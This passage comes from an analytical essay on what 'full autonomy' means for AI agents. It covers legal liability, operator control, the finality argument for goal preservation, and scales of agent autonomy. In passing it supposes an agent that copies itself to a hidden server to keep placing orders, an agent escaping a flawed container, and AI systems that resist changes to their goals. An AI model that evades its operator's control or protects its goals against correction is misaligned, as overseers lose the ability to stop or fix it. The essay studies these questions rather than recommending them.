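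The second half of Degioanni's statement is harder to defend. If an agent's autonomy ended at its guardrails, agents would never get past them, yet he also told Live Science that companies should assume agents will try and should limit the damage if they succeed. An agent's autonomy ends where its guardrails actually hold, which may not be where the operator intended. Degioanni also has a commercial interest in this account, because a company that blames its guardrails for an incident is a likely customer for a security firm.

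### Who answers for what a system does

Courts and legislatures have applied a similar idea to responsibility. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Its employees later said that passengers couldn't, and Moffatt claimed the $880 fare difference, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability* (2024).

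The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", Business Law Today reports, but argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information elsewhere on the site. It also argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in February 2024 and found for Moffatt. In its reasoning, quoted in Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal took Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

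Many accounts of the case say Air Canada claimed that its chatbot was a legal person. That was the tribunal's reading of the argument, and the airline may never have put it that way. Lenczner Slaght (2024), a Canadian law firm, adds that apparently nobody gave evidence about what kind of chatbot it was or who had built it, so it could have been a simple script. The tribunal didn't need to know, because its reasoning would have been the same for a static web page.

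California has since added a rule about this to its civil code. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who introduced the bill, said that AI had coaxed children into self-harm and even suicide, according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The Assembly passed the bill 78 to 0 in its final vote, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

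The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still present evidence that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was partly to blame. For example, a company whose agent deleted a customer's files couldn't plead that the agent had acted on its own, but it could present evidence that a hacker had tampered with the agent.

Criminal law is less settled, because many crimes depend on what the accused knew or intended. An AI system can't be the accused because it isn't a legal person, and its operator may not have known what the system was doing. Joanna Smykowski, a New York attorney, told Live Science that she didn't think a company could escape responsibility by saying "that the AI acted on its own".

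These rules show who has to answer for the harm, but they don't prove that AI systems have no real autonomy. Air Canada's argument covered its "servants" (the legal term for employees) as well as its chatbot. Companies routinely answer for what their employees do at work, but that doesn't mean a ticket clerk has no autonomy. AB 316 defines artificial intelligence as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". California's legislators evidently thought that AI systems could have some autonomy, and they stopped defendants from using it as an excuse.

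### People have makers too

Johnson and Verdicchio argue that a machine's goal always traces back to a human designer's choice, even if another machine designed it, since somebody must have designed that machine or an earlier one. But people's ambitions can also be traced to things they didn't choose, such as their genes, parents and schooling. If being made and shaped by others rules out autonomy, no human has ever been autonomous either.

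Some defenders accept this. Bradshaw and colleagues say outright that no person is competent in every situation, and the Defense Science Board said much the same about soldiers. Their position is consistent, but if nothing has ever been fully autonomous, it is uninformative to say that no AI system has been. People would also still need a word for what an adult living on her own has and a prisoner lacks, and could then ask whether any AI system has it.

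A person can be autonomous even if others deliberately shaped her goals. Some parents raise a daughter to take over the family shop. If she grows up wanting to run it, and runs it as she sees fit, her parents' plan doesn't make her less autonomous than other shop owners. This counts against another possible answer, that designers choose a machine's goals deliberately, whereas nobody designs a child.

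A better reply separates where a system came from and who controls it now. The daughter's parents shaped her, but now that she has grown up they can't change her goals, set her spending limit or switch her off. The owner of the stationery shop can do all of these things to her purchasing agent at any time. The agent lacks full autonomy because the owner still has this control, regardless of who wrote the software. This also explains why a prisoner gains autonomy on release even though his upbringing hasn't changed.

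The reply works, but it gives up part of the original view. If origins don't matter, the fact that somebody designed a system, deployed it or gave it its first task no longer counts against its autonomy. Anyone who gives this reply must therefore drop Johnson and Verdicchio's tracing argument. They must also drop the first half of Degioanni's statement, because a person who hands something over may not be able to get it back.

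The word "always" is also too strong. Whether anyone still controls a particular system is a question of fact, and the answer could be no. A single program that people built but nobody can now change, restrict or stop would be a counterexample, at least with respect to outside control. Blockchain contracts that nobody can alter are possible examples.

Control can also be partial or late. When Remote Agent took command of Deep Space 1, a radio command from Earth took more than six minutes to reach the spacecraft. NASA kept its authority over the spacecraft but could not correct a mistake during those minutes. Software agents run much closer to their operators, but they also act much faster. Everett Lupton, an attorney in Virginia, told Live Science that nobody can track every action an advanced agent takes when it makes many decisions in a short time. An operator who can stop an agent may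 still do so too late to prevent a serious mistake.

Under the revised view, most deployed systems are still not fully autonomous. Waymo can take its cars off the road, and OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could cut off nearly all of the agents that Staufer and colleagues reviewed. But somebody has to check this for each system, because a stop button helps only if it works and whoever controls it notices the problem in time.

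We can't use the law for this check, because a company can remain legally responsible for a system it no longer controls in practice. A carmaker may be liable for faulty brakes on a car it sold years ago and can't recall in time. A company that publishes an AI model for anyone to download can't delete the copies, but under AB 316 it is still a defendant who "developed" the model, though it might have other defences. Suppose the shop's agent copied itself to a server the owner couldn't find and kept placing orders in her name. If a supplier sued her in California for the harm, she couldn't use the agent's autonomy as a defence, even though the agent would be acting autonomously by then.

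## The view that full autonomy means choosing one's own goals

People who think full autonomy means choosing one's own goals wouldn't call a purchasing agent fully autonomous even if it had escaped to a hidden server, because it would still be buying stationery on its owner's instructions.

### Giving oneself the law

The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1785 of the capacity to "give oneself the law". In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig contrasts this with how engineers use the word "autonomous". They apply it to a self-driving car even though they have already fixed the car's purpose, which is to drive safely and efficiently from one place to another. Totschnig finds this sense "oddly weak". He uses "full autonomy" for the capacity to choose one's own goals, as when an agent decides by itself to devote its efforts to gaining knowledge or bringing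 about justice. An agent whose goal is predetermined and unchangeable doesn't have this capacity.

A woman whose parents raised her to run the family shop could be fully autonomous in this sense, because she could decide at forty that she no longer wants to be a shopkeeper, whereas a Waymo car can't decide to give up driving.

Some AI researchers use a similar standard. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) adopt a three-level scale that Zeigler published in 1990. A system at level 1 achieves objectives that people set, one at level 2 can adapt to changes in its environment, and one at level 3 develops its own objectives. Adewumi and colleagues define fully autonomous AI as level 3 AI without responsible human oversight, and they argue that nobody should allow it. Their definition is stricter than Totschnig's, which would also include a system that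 chose its own goals while a competent person watched and could stop it.

### Why a rational agent might never change its goal

The best-known argument that software couldn't meet Totschnig's standard appears in the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who have all written about the long-term risks of AI. Totschnig, who rejects it, calls it the finality argument:

1. A rational agent has a final goal. In software, this is usually a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score.
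2. The agent judges each action by how well it expects the action to serve that goal.
3. Changing the final goal is itself an action, which the agent might carry out by rewriting part of its own code.
4. An agent that changed its goal would stop working towards the old one, which would make the old one less likely to come about.
5. When the agent decides whether to make the change, it is still judging by the old goal. By that standard the change is a mistake, so the agent never makes it.

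Suppose the stationery shop's agent could rewrite its own final goal, which is to keep the shelves full for as many weeks as possible. If it left the goal alone, it might expect 50 full weeks next year. If it switched to collecting fountain pens, it might expect two before the paper ran out. The switch would produce a much better pen collection, but the agent gives no weight to pen collections when it decides.

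Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, lists goal preservation among several tendencies he expects in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this tendency "goal-content integrity" and limits it to final goals, since an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns.

Bostrom says an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, but he describes four situations in which it might change them anyway. It might adopt the final goal of honouring its commitments, and let others verify this, because nobody would make a deal with it otherwise. It might have reason to satisfy or frustrate other agents' preferences about its goals. It might already have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or it might discard part of a complicated goal because storing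 that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. In most of these cases, the agent changes its goal because the change serves a goal it already has.

If the finality argument is right, greater intelligence wouldn't make a system more autonomous in Kant's sense. Bostrom thinks almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a system far cleverer than people could keep maximising the number of paperclips. Totschnig points out that the same argument is a reason for hope, because a system that really had the goal of serving humanity would keep that goal too.

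### Totschnig's objections

Totschnig begins with two objections that he admits are inconclusive. People sometimes change their ultimate goals, so perhaps machines could too. For example, a woman devoted to a political cause may abandon it and dedicate her life to her family. Defenders of the finality argument reply that evolution gave people a jumble of competing drives, so she never had a single final goal to change. They add that engineers could build a machine without this flaw. Totschnig thinks this reply is probably partly true in some cases.

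Totschnig then suggests that being able to reconsider one's goals looks like a hallmark of intelligence. Anyone who tried to turn the universe into paperclips would seem mad. Bostrom knows this and chose a strange goal partly to show that a machine needn't share human ideas of what is sensible. Totschnig agrees that we shouldn't assume machines will be like us, but adds that it is hard to tell which features of human intelligence are unique to humans when we know no other kind.

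Totschnig's main objection, which he considers decisive, is to the argument's assumption that an agent's final goal is separate from its understanding of the world. Existing machines seem to confirm this assumption, because a programmer could give the same self-driving car the goal of knocking over stop signs. But he thinks that as a more general intelligence learned about the world, it might come to understand its goal differently or stop regarding it as valid.

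His example of a change in meaning comes from Petersen (2017). A superintelligent system has the goal of maximising the number of paperclips, and it has used up all the paper, and all the people who could have clipped it, to make more of them. This raises the question of whether a bent piece of wire is still a paperclip if nobody can ever use it to hold paper together. If the system foresees this question and decides that the answer is no, it won't turn the universe into bent wire. Its goal is still "maximise paperclips", but what it does depends on how it answers a difficult question about what a paperclip is.

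A programmer could try to avoid the problem by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes, without mentioning what the objects are for. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on scientific theories, which could turn out to be wrong. The definition of the metre, for instance, depends on the speed of light in a vacuum. If someone gave us an instruction about phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, we would have to decide whether to follow it literally or guess what its author would have wanted had they known modern chemistry.

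Defenders can answer that the goal hasn't changed in any of these cases. Bostrom says in a footnote that an agent whose picture of the world changes might translate its old goal into the new terms. Totschnig thinks such reinterpretation is in practice full autonomy, because nobody can predict where it will lead. But an agent can be unpredictable without choosing its own goals. An employee who has to work out what a vague instruction means may surprise her manager while still trying to follow it.

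Totschnig's more ambitious argument is that a general intelligence would understand that an agent has reason to pursue a goal only because of some value or principle behind it. It would therefore check whether its own goal had such a basis, and adopt only goals that seemed valid in light of the values it recognised. Philosophers disagree about where values come from. Totschnig considers four possible sources (the objective world, reason, evolution and the agent's own will) and expects a general AI to change its original goal whichever is correct.

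This would answer the finality argument if understanding that a goal is pointless were enough to make an agent drop it. But a program could explain persuasively why making paperclips is pointless and still keep making them. Totschnig says we can be sure that a general AI wouldn't pursue just any goal we gave it, but he doesn't show how the understanding would change what the system does. Bostrom had already discussed this gap, citing David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate action. He adds that even if moral facts do motivate anyone who fully grasps them, an agent could be excellent at planning and lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

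Part of the paper is also out of date. Totschnig says existing systems keep their goals because they understand only one domain and their understanding stays fixed while they run. That was a fair description of a self-driving car in 2020. But the language models behind today's agents can discuss Kant as well as stock levels, so narrow understanding no longer explains why a purchasing agent sticks to purchasing. Totschnig could reply that these models still don't understand the world in the general way he has in mind, or that they learn too little while running. If neither is true, his theory predicts that some of them would already be questioning their goals and acting on the answers.

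Totschnig says he is arguing that a fully autonomous AI is possible in general, and doesn't mean to imply that anyone can build one today.

### How programmers represent goals and values

The computer scientist Louise Dennis replied to Totschnig in the same journal with *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020). She agrees that an AI system might change its final goal, but she gives more mundane reasons.

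She notes first that many programs have no utility function. In some branches of AI, a goal describes a state of affairs that the program either achieves or doesn't. The goal would then be "enough paperclips", and the program could stop when it had them. Such a program may have several goals and no final one. But researchers have no widely accepted method for it to add goals, so it doesn't meet Totschnig's standard either.

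Even a program with a utility function may not follow it strictly. Calculating the best action can take too long, so a program may choose one that is good enough, or choose a safe action over a risky one with a higher average score. It must also predict the results of its actions from an imperfect model of the world, since a perfect model would have to be as complex as the world. An agent that would never knowingly change its goal could therefore do so by accident. Dennis thinks the same difficulties could lead people to build systems that sometimes change their utility functions deliberately.

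Dennis's other main disagreement with Totschnig is about whether a fixed final goal rules out full autonomy. She imagines a system with the permanent goal of serving humanity that takes up and drops lesser goals as circumstances change. It might make paperclips until there were enough, and then switch to something more useful. Many people would call such a system fully autonomous. Totschnig would presumably disagree, because its final goal never changes. Dennis doesn't think philosophers have settled the meaning of autonomy firmly enough to prove him right, but her example shows that a system could choose its own projects for decades without meeting his standard.

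Dennis also looks at how researchers have put values into programs. One team designed an "ethical governor" that can veto an autonomous weapon's choice of target under the laws of war. Another extended the idea so that the ethical part of the program can prompt the rest to consider more options. In both designs, values limit how the system pursues its goal but don't give it new goals. Dennis sees no reason in principle why values couldn't also generate goals. If people could choose the values and make them permanent, she says, they might get a system that is both fully autonomous and friendly. Totschnig's examples all involve values that a system finds for itself, and Dennis isn't sure whether he thinks this is essential.

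A more recent paper, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025), disputes the finality argument's account of rationality. It argues that an agent can abandon its goal without failing to be rational about means and ends. The agent pursues the goal for as long as it has it, and neglecting it afterwards isn't a failure because the goal is no longer its own. The paper claims only that this kind of rationality doesn't forbid agents from abandoning their goals, not that they will.

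On the forum LessWrong, a critic responds to *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic says that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent it.

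Another participant puts the disagreement in mathematical terms. Let sₜ be the state of the world at time t. An agent could score a plan by adding up V₀(sₜ) over all future times, where V₀ is its current goal, or by adding up Vₜ(sₜ), where Vₜ is the goal it will have at time t. An agent that uses the first sum will protect its current goal, as in the fountain pen example, while one that uses the second has a reason to give itself a goal that is very easy to achieve. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) had earlier reached a similar result, that an agent resists changes to its goal if it uses its current goal to evaluate the future.

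The finality argument therefore holds for agents that plan in a particular way, and somebody would have to check whether a real system does. Agents built on language models may not add up scores. But an agent that switched to an easy goal to get a high score would be a poor example of Kantian autonomy, because its scoring rule would determine what it did.

### Reasons, ethics and self-control

John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim, who study business ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, think that choosing goals freely isn't autonomy. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2019), they compare it to a child insisting that two plus two is five because that is his autonomous choice. On their account, an action is autonomous only if the agent's own reasons can explain it. A mosquito bites because of its chemistry, and a hiccup has causes but no reasons, whereas holding one's breath to stop hiccups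 has both.

Hooker and Kim then argue that reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent, and that ethical principles are conditions for coherence. Someone who lies whenever it is convenient must accept that everyone with the same reason may lie too. If everyone did, nobody would believe the lies and lying would be pointless, so the liar's reasoning defeats itself. A driverless ambulance that used its siren to save time on routine trips would fail the same test, because drivers would ignore sirens if every ambulance did this. They conclude that a truly autonomous machine couldn't act unethically, and that a machine that did would be independent of human control but not autonomous.

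But bad reasons often explain actions well. A fraudster who lies to pensioners knows that he relies on most other people being honest. His plan may fail Hooker and Kim's test, but it is still obvious why he lied. If his lie isn't an autonomous action, it is also hard to see why we should blame him for it. Their conclusion also offers little protection from dangerous machines, because a machine that harmed people would not qualify as truly autonomous. They don't claim that anyone can build a truly autonomous machine, and they call the task "extremely daunting".

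Their distinction between causes and reasons is more useful. They say the output of a robot's neural network causes its behaviour but is not a reason for it. To be autonomous, the robot would have to produce its true reasons and be able to test them. A language model can easily write a justification for an order of pens, but the justification may have had nothing to do with the order.

Michael Wheeler, another philosopher, defines autonomy as control over oneself. In *Autonomy*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, he points out that this doesn't require control over everything that affects one's behaviour. A footballer can't control the wind, but a skilled player can allow for it and score from a free kick.

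Wheeler borrows three measures of self-control from Margaret Boden, who has written on AI and artificial life. The first is how far an agent's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour. The second is how far those mechanisms organise themselves instead of following an outside design, as when simulated birds flock because each follows a few simple rules about its neighbours. The third is how far the agent can reflect on the mechanisms and change them.

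He thinks full autonomy requires more than a high score on all three. A fully autonomous agent must be able to arrive at its own plan for its life and revise it in light of experience and evidence. His view is close to Totschnig's, though he admits that it is hard to say what makes a plan the agent's own, and that the answer may require a theory of the self. He describes the fully autonomous superintelligence that people fear as "thankfully still fictional".

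### When a changed goal counts as chosen

Adewumi and colleagues are less cautious. They write that researchers have recently observed AI agents modifying their goals, and cite tests of advanced models from 2024. But a goal can change in many ways, and an agent doesn't choose all of them. The shop's agent could end up with a new goal in any of these ways:

| How the goal changes | What happens in the shop | Does the agent choose the new goal? |
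|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's developer rewards it for high sales in practice tasks, and it now pushes expensive pens whatever the owner asks for | No, the training produced the goal |
| Drift | During a long run, a summary leaves out most of the owner's instructions, and the agent works only on the part about pens | No, the agent lost information |
| Error | The agent edits a settings file to speed up its orders and overwrites its goal | No, it chose the edit but not the result |
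| Reinterpretation | The agent decides that a shelf counts as stocked if customers can order the goods online | Doubtful, since it is still trying to do what the owner said |
| Bargaining | Suppliers won't deal with the agent unless it makes keeping its promises a final goal | Yes, but for the sake of its old goal |
| Reflection | The agent concludes that the shop wastes paper and starts working to reduce waste instead | Yes |

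Only the last case clearly fits Totschnig's idea of full autonomy. Dennis's accidental changes refute the claim that an agent's goal can never change, but an agent that overwrites its goal by mistake hasn't chosen its new goal.

Training is the hardest case, because it resembles the upbringing of the shopkeeper's daughter. Wheeler's account suggests the same test for both. A goal that came from training could become the agent's own if the agent could later examine it and give it up, but kept it for reasons it could state. If the agent can't do this, an unexpected goal only shows that its developers failed to get the behaviour they wanted.

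An investigator can't observe a choice directly, but some behaviour would be good evidence of one. Suppose the shop's agent starts buying fountain pens. The investigator would first check whether the owner's instructions, the supplier's emails or anything the developer has disclosed about the training suggested it. She would then check whether the purchases served the assigned goal. If the agent stops buying pens once the owner tells it that they don't sell, they were probably part of a plan to stock the shelves. If it keeps buying them while the shop runs out of paper, it is giving up its assigned goal for something else.

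That could still be a fault. The investigator would restart the agent, reword its instructions and see whether it buys pens again. She would also ask it why it buys them and check whether its answer predicts what it does next. If it says that it values craftsmanship, it should choose a well-made pen over a cheap one, and perhaps a well-made notebook over either. She would then give it evidence against its reasons, for example that machines had made all the pens. An agent that changed its purchases in response would look much more like one that had chosen its goal than an agent that kept buying pens regardless.

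Even then, the pens might serve some higher goal that she hadn't found. Totschnig notices this problem in a paper by Witkowski and Stathis, who say that an autonomous agent must set its own agenda of goals. Their agent sets its agenda using a ranking of preferences that somebody gave it, so Totschnig argues that it has chosen only subgoals. Watching an agent from outside could never completely rule out such a ranking. The same is true of people, but we still believe some of them when they say they have changed their minds about what matters.

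## The view that autonomy comes in separate parts and degrees

People who hold the fourth view think a single yes or no can't describe a system's autonomy, because a system can have a lot of autonomy in one respect and none in another. For them, nobody can answer "Is it fully autonomous?" without knowing which respect is meant. People who hold the three earlier views do answer yes or no, each using a single criterion (whether anyone intervenes, who keeps control, or who picks the goals).

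### Autonomous from whom, and about what

Cristiano Castelfranchi, an Italian cognitive scientist who was writing about the autonomy of software agents by the 1990s, treats autonomy as a relation in which a system is autonomous from someone about something. Calling the purchasing agent autonomous is therefore incomplete without saying from whom and about what. With approvals off, the stationery shop's agent is autonomous from the owner about pack sizes, but not about the 500-dollar ceiling. It is autonomous from the supplier about what to order, but not about prices. A Waymo car is autonomous from Waymo's remote staff about steering, but not from California's Department of Motor Vehicles about which roads it may use.

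*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines an agent's "user" as whoever makes the request, which can be a person or another AI agent. In the paper's example, a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialist agent. The specialist may never hear from a person, but it still works on whatever the chatbot sends. Its maker could truthfully advertise that no human directs it, and a customer could wrongly conclude that nothing directs it.

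On Castelfranchi's account, each fully specified claim about autonomy still has a yes-or-no answer, but systems are hard to put in a single order. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) expresses this mathematically for permissions. Let A ⪯ B mean that authority A is no more permissive than authority B in any respect. Suppose that under A the shop's agent may spend 500 dollars a week at either of two suppliers. If the owner only raises the ceiling to 1,000 dollars, giving authority B, then A ⪯ B. If she instead raises the ceiling to 1,000 dollars and removes one supplier, giving authority C, then neither A ⪯ C nor C ⪯ A is true. Under C the agent can place an 800-dollar order, which A doesn't allow, but it can no longer order from the removed supplier, which A does allow.

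Some pairs of systems can't be ranked by autonomy, because each system is more autonomous than the other in some respect. Mathematicians call this kind of ordering a partial order. A scale with a single list of levels has to rank every pair, so its designers must decide which respects count, and different designers have made different choices.

### Scales for AI agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapted SAE's levels for cars to AI agents in general. They call the person or people who direct an agent its principal, and their scale has six levels:

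- No autonomy (0): the system can act only as the principal dictates.
- Restricted (1): it can do one task by itself, and the principal directly oversees everything else.
- Partial (2): it can do a range of tasks, but the principal must be ready to take over at any time.
- Intermediate (3): it does most tasks independently but needs the principal's input for critical decisions.
- High (4): it does all tasks independently in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it outside them.
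- Full (5): it does all tasks without oversight or control.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel separate autonomy from three other properties: generality, the complexity of an agent's goals, and "efficacy", or how much the agent can change its surroundings. Their efficacy table is equivalent to adding two scores. An agent gets 1, 2 or 3 for how much it can change its environment, plus 0 if the environment is a simulation, 1 if the agent can affect the outside world only through people, or 2 if it handles physical things directly. An agent that can only observe scores 0 in every environment. A weak agent in the physical world (1 + 2) therefore scores the same as a moderately powerful one that works through people (2 + 1). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer this as a rough guide and say it needs refinement. It does for software agents, because the three environments don't cover cases like OpenClaw's deletion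 of a manager's emails, in which the inbox was real but the agent neither acted through people nor handled physical things.

At the top level of the autonomy scale, "all tasks" could mean two things. If it means every possible task, the level requires generality as well as autonomy, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list generality separately. A reordering script that nobody could stop would then fall short of full autonomy because it can only buy paper. If "all tasks" means the tasks the system is meant to do, the script qualifies. Either way, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't recommend building a fully autonomous system, because the principal loses control of it. They make an exception for one that has limited capabilities, reliable aims and no way to affect much outside its confines.

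In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang instead grade an agent by what is left for its user to do. They illustrate all five levels with the same model, tools and request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy. At the first level the user is an operator, who plans the research while the agent suggests search terms. A collaborator divides the work with the agent, perhaps leaving it to summarise reports while she analyses the data. A consultant comments on the agent's plan, and the agent revises it. An approver hears from the agent only when it needs something like a password or a signature. At the top level the user is an observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch but can't give the agent any input.

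Since the model never changes, the differences in level come entirely from the design. A developer can move an agent from the fourth level to the fifth by removing the user's ways of giving it input, which may not make the agent any better at research. And because the observer keeps the off-switch, an agent can be fully autonomous on this scale even though a person can stop it at any moment.

Feng and his colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level of autonomy. An evaluator sets a pass mark and runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent passes, it is at the fifth level. If it fails, a user helps a little more in each round until it passes, and the amount of help determines its level. This test can conflict with their definition, by which an agent that works unattended is highly autonomous even if it does a bad job, because its designers gave the user no part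 in the work. The test would place such an agent at a lower level because it needs help to do the job well.

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, avoid running agents at all. They read the code that connects the model to its tools, which is cheaper and can't cause an accident. Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents, on five attributes. The numbers in the table are how many of the ten applications they placed at each level:

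| Attribute | Least autonomy | Middle | Most autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only (0) | Ready-made tools for specific actions (2) | Can run any code (8) |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power (1) | A container that protects the host computer (2) | Access to the internet and the host computer (7) |
| Order of work | Fixed in advance (2) | Flexible but finite (5) | No set end (3) |
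| Human involvement | Always consults the user (2) | Consults the user about when to stop (1) | Never consults the user (7) |
| Visibility | Dashboards or explanations for the user (5) | Logs (5) | No logs (0) |

No application had the most autonomy on every attribute. GPT-Academic is especially mixed. Its agents can run any code, access both the internet and the host computer, and keep working with no set stopping point, but they always consult the user.

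Cihon and colleagues don't add up the five scores, which is wise because a total could rank a program that always consults a person as more autonomous than one that never does. With 1 point for the least autonomy and 3 for the most, GPT-Academic, which always consults a person, would total 12. AutoTx, which never consults its user but has tighter limits elsewhere, would total 11.

The raters agreed reasonably well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But kappa was only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add custom tools that are hard to trace. Raters also can't tell from code what an agent will do in a situation its developers didn't foresee. Cihon and colleagues admit they don't know how to compare an agent that asks for approval after every mouse click with one that asks only after trying several tools by itself.

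At ExxonMobil, Zheng and colleagues rate agents for ability and for authorised autonomy, each on a five-level scale. In their nicknames for the levels of authorised autonomy, people are "hands on" when they call the agent for a single task, "instructions on" when it only advises, and "eyes on" when it acts under supervision. They are "mind on" when they set the goals and limits but don't supervise the steps, and "mind off" when they set only the policies. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay within the first three levels. One of their systems helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could act under supervision, but the company allows it only to advise, because nobody can undo a sizing mistake once the equipment is down a well.

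Their top level, at which the organisation has delegated as much as it can, is much less extreme than Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, at which the principal has lost control. Even with its mind off, the organisation has written the policies the agent works under and remains accountable for the results. Shajari adds that the right level can fall even when the agent stays the same. For example, a company might let a trading agent place orders in a calm market but only recommend them in a crash.

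### Writing code beyond predefined constraints

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) give two definitions of full autonomy in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, and whether today's coding agents qualify depends on which one is used. The four researchers work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, and that developers should not hand over all of it.

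Mitchell and colleagues' table ranks systems by how much of a program's behaviour the model determines. At the lowest level, the program only displays the model's output. At the second, the output selects one of two paths through the program. At the third, the model chooses a tool and its inputs, and at the fourth it decides which step to take next and whether to continue. At the highest level, the model "creates & executes new code", and they call the system a fully autonomous agent. The table also lists who is in control at each level. People still decide which functions exist at the fourth level, but only the system is listed at the highest.

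Coding agents routinely reach that level. In Anthropic's example of the failing tests, by its third pass through the loop Claude Code had edited a file and run the result. The table doesn't cover who approved the edit, what the run could cost or which files the agent could open.

Mitchell and colleagues, however, define fully autonomous agents in their introduction as systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent in a container can write any program, but the program can access only what is in the container. Operators usually set some constraint like this, such as a list of folders, a blocked network connection or a spending cap. An agent that works within such limits meets the definition in the table but not the one in the introduction.

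The evidence supports saying only that AI systems usually fail the stricter definition of full autonomy. By Cihon and colleagues' published scores, five of the ten applications they assessed could run any code and reach the internet and the host computer without ever consulting the user. Some of the five are platforms for building agents, so a builder could add limits, and all five still need a computer and model access that somebody provides. Whether they fail the stricter definition depends on what counts as a constraint. A few open-source agents may already be fully autonomous if only technical barriers around the code count, but it is hard to think of one that is if budgets and accounts count too.

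The word "capable" causes another difficulty. Suppose a container has an unnoticed flaw that would let a program escape. The agent inside may be capable of running code beyond its constraints, although it never has and its operator believes it can't. Its classification then depends on the container's security as much as on the agent.

Mitchell and colleagues probably have the stricter definition in mind, because they object that complete freedom to write and run code could let a system override human control. Under the table's definition, their proposal implies that developers should never have built Codex or Claude Code, whereas the stricter definition allows both as long as the constraints hold.

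### One coding agent on every scale

Suppose the stationery shop also sells online, and the checkout page has a bug. One evening the owner sets a coding agent to work on it with approvals off and a budget of 20 dollars. The agent works in a container that holds a copy of the website's code and has no network connection except the one to the model. The owner can read the agent's log and stop the run from her phone, but she can't send it messages. In the morning she will review the changes and decide whether to publish them.

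| Scale | Where the agent falls | Is that full autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | High, the second-highest level: it does the whole job alone, but only in conditions the owner set | No |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | The top level: the owner can only watch or switch it off | Yes |
| Cihon and colleagues | Most autonomy on actions and human involvement, middle on order of work and visibility, least on environment | There is no overall level |
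| Zheng and colleagues | Fourth of five for capability, and fourth of five for authorised autonomy, since nobody supervises the steps | No |
| Mitchell and colleagues, table | The top level: it writes and runs new code | Yes |
| Mitchell and colleagues, introduction | Semi-autonomous: its code can't reach anything outside the container | No |

Some of these placements are debatable. ExxonMobil's reviewers might put the agent at "eyes on", because the owner can discard everything it did. The definition in 2005 guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, would add a "yes". That definition, which Cihon and colleagues quote, requires only that a fully autonomous system be able to do its job unaided "within a defined scope", and the container is a defined scope.

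Small changes to the set-up show what each scale measures. If the owner adds a chat box for sending the agent hints, the agent drops from the top level in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, even if she never uses it. Its place on the other scales needn't change. If she connects the container to the internet instead, the agent becomes far more dangerous, but of the five schemes, only Cihon and colleagues' is certain to reflect the change, under environment. Removing the 20-dollar budget would also affect their score for the order of work, since the run would no longer have a set end.

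So a vendor could cite two published scales to call this agent fully autonomous, and a sceptic could cite two others to disagree, without either being wrong about the agent itself. A buyer would learn more from the description of the set-up than from the level any scale assigns.

A sceptic might reply that splitting autonomy into parts avoids the question. People who ask whether a system is fully autonomous often worry specifically that nobody will be able to stop it, and levels can make that worry look smaller than it is. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the principal gives up some decisions when an agent moves from the third level to the fourth. The move from the fourth to the fifth is also a single step, but it differs in kind because she gives up the power to take any of those decisions back.

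I think the sceptic is right about this, and that the fourth view can accommodate the point. For any particular system, "Can anyone still stop it?" and "Did a person approve this order?" each have a yes-or-no answer, but it is a mistake to expect one word to answer both. Someone who wants a strict meaning for "full" can still ask whether any system has had all four kinds of autonomy (in action, goals, permissions and resources) at once. That question is clear, but a "no" wouldn't show whether a system lacked one kind or all four.

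### How much autonomy people give their agents

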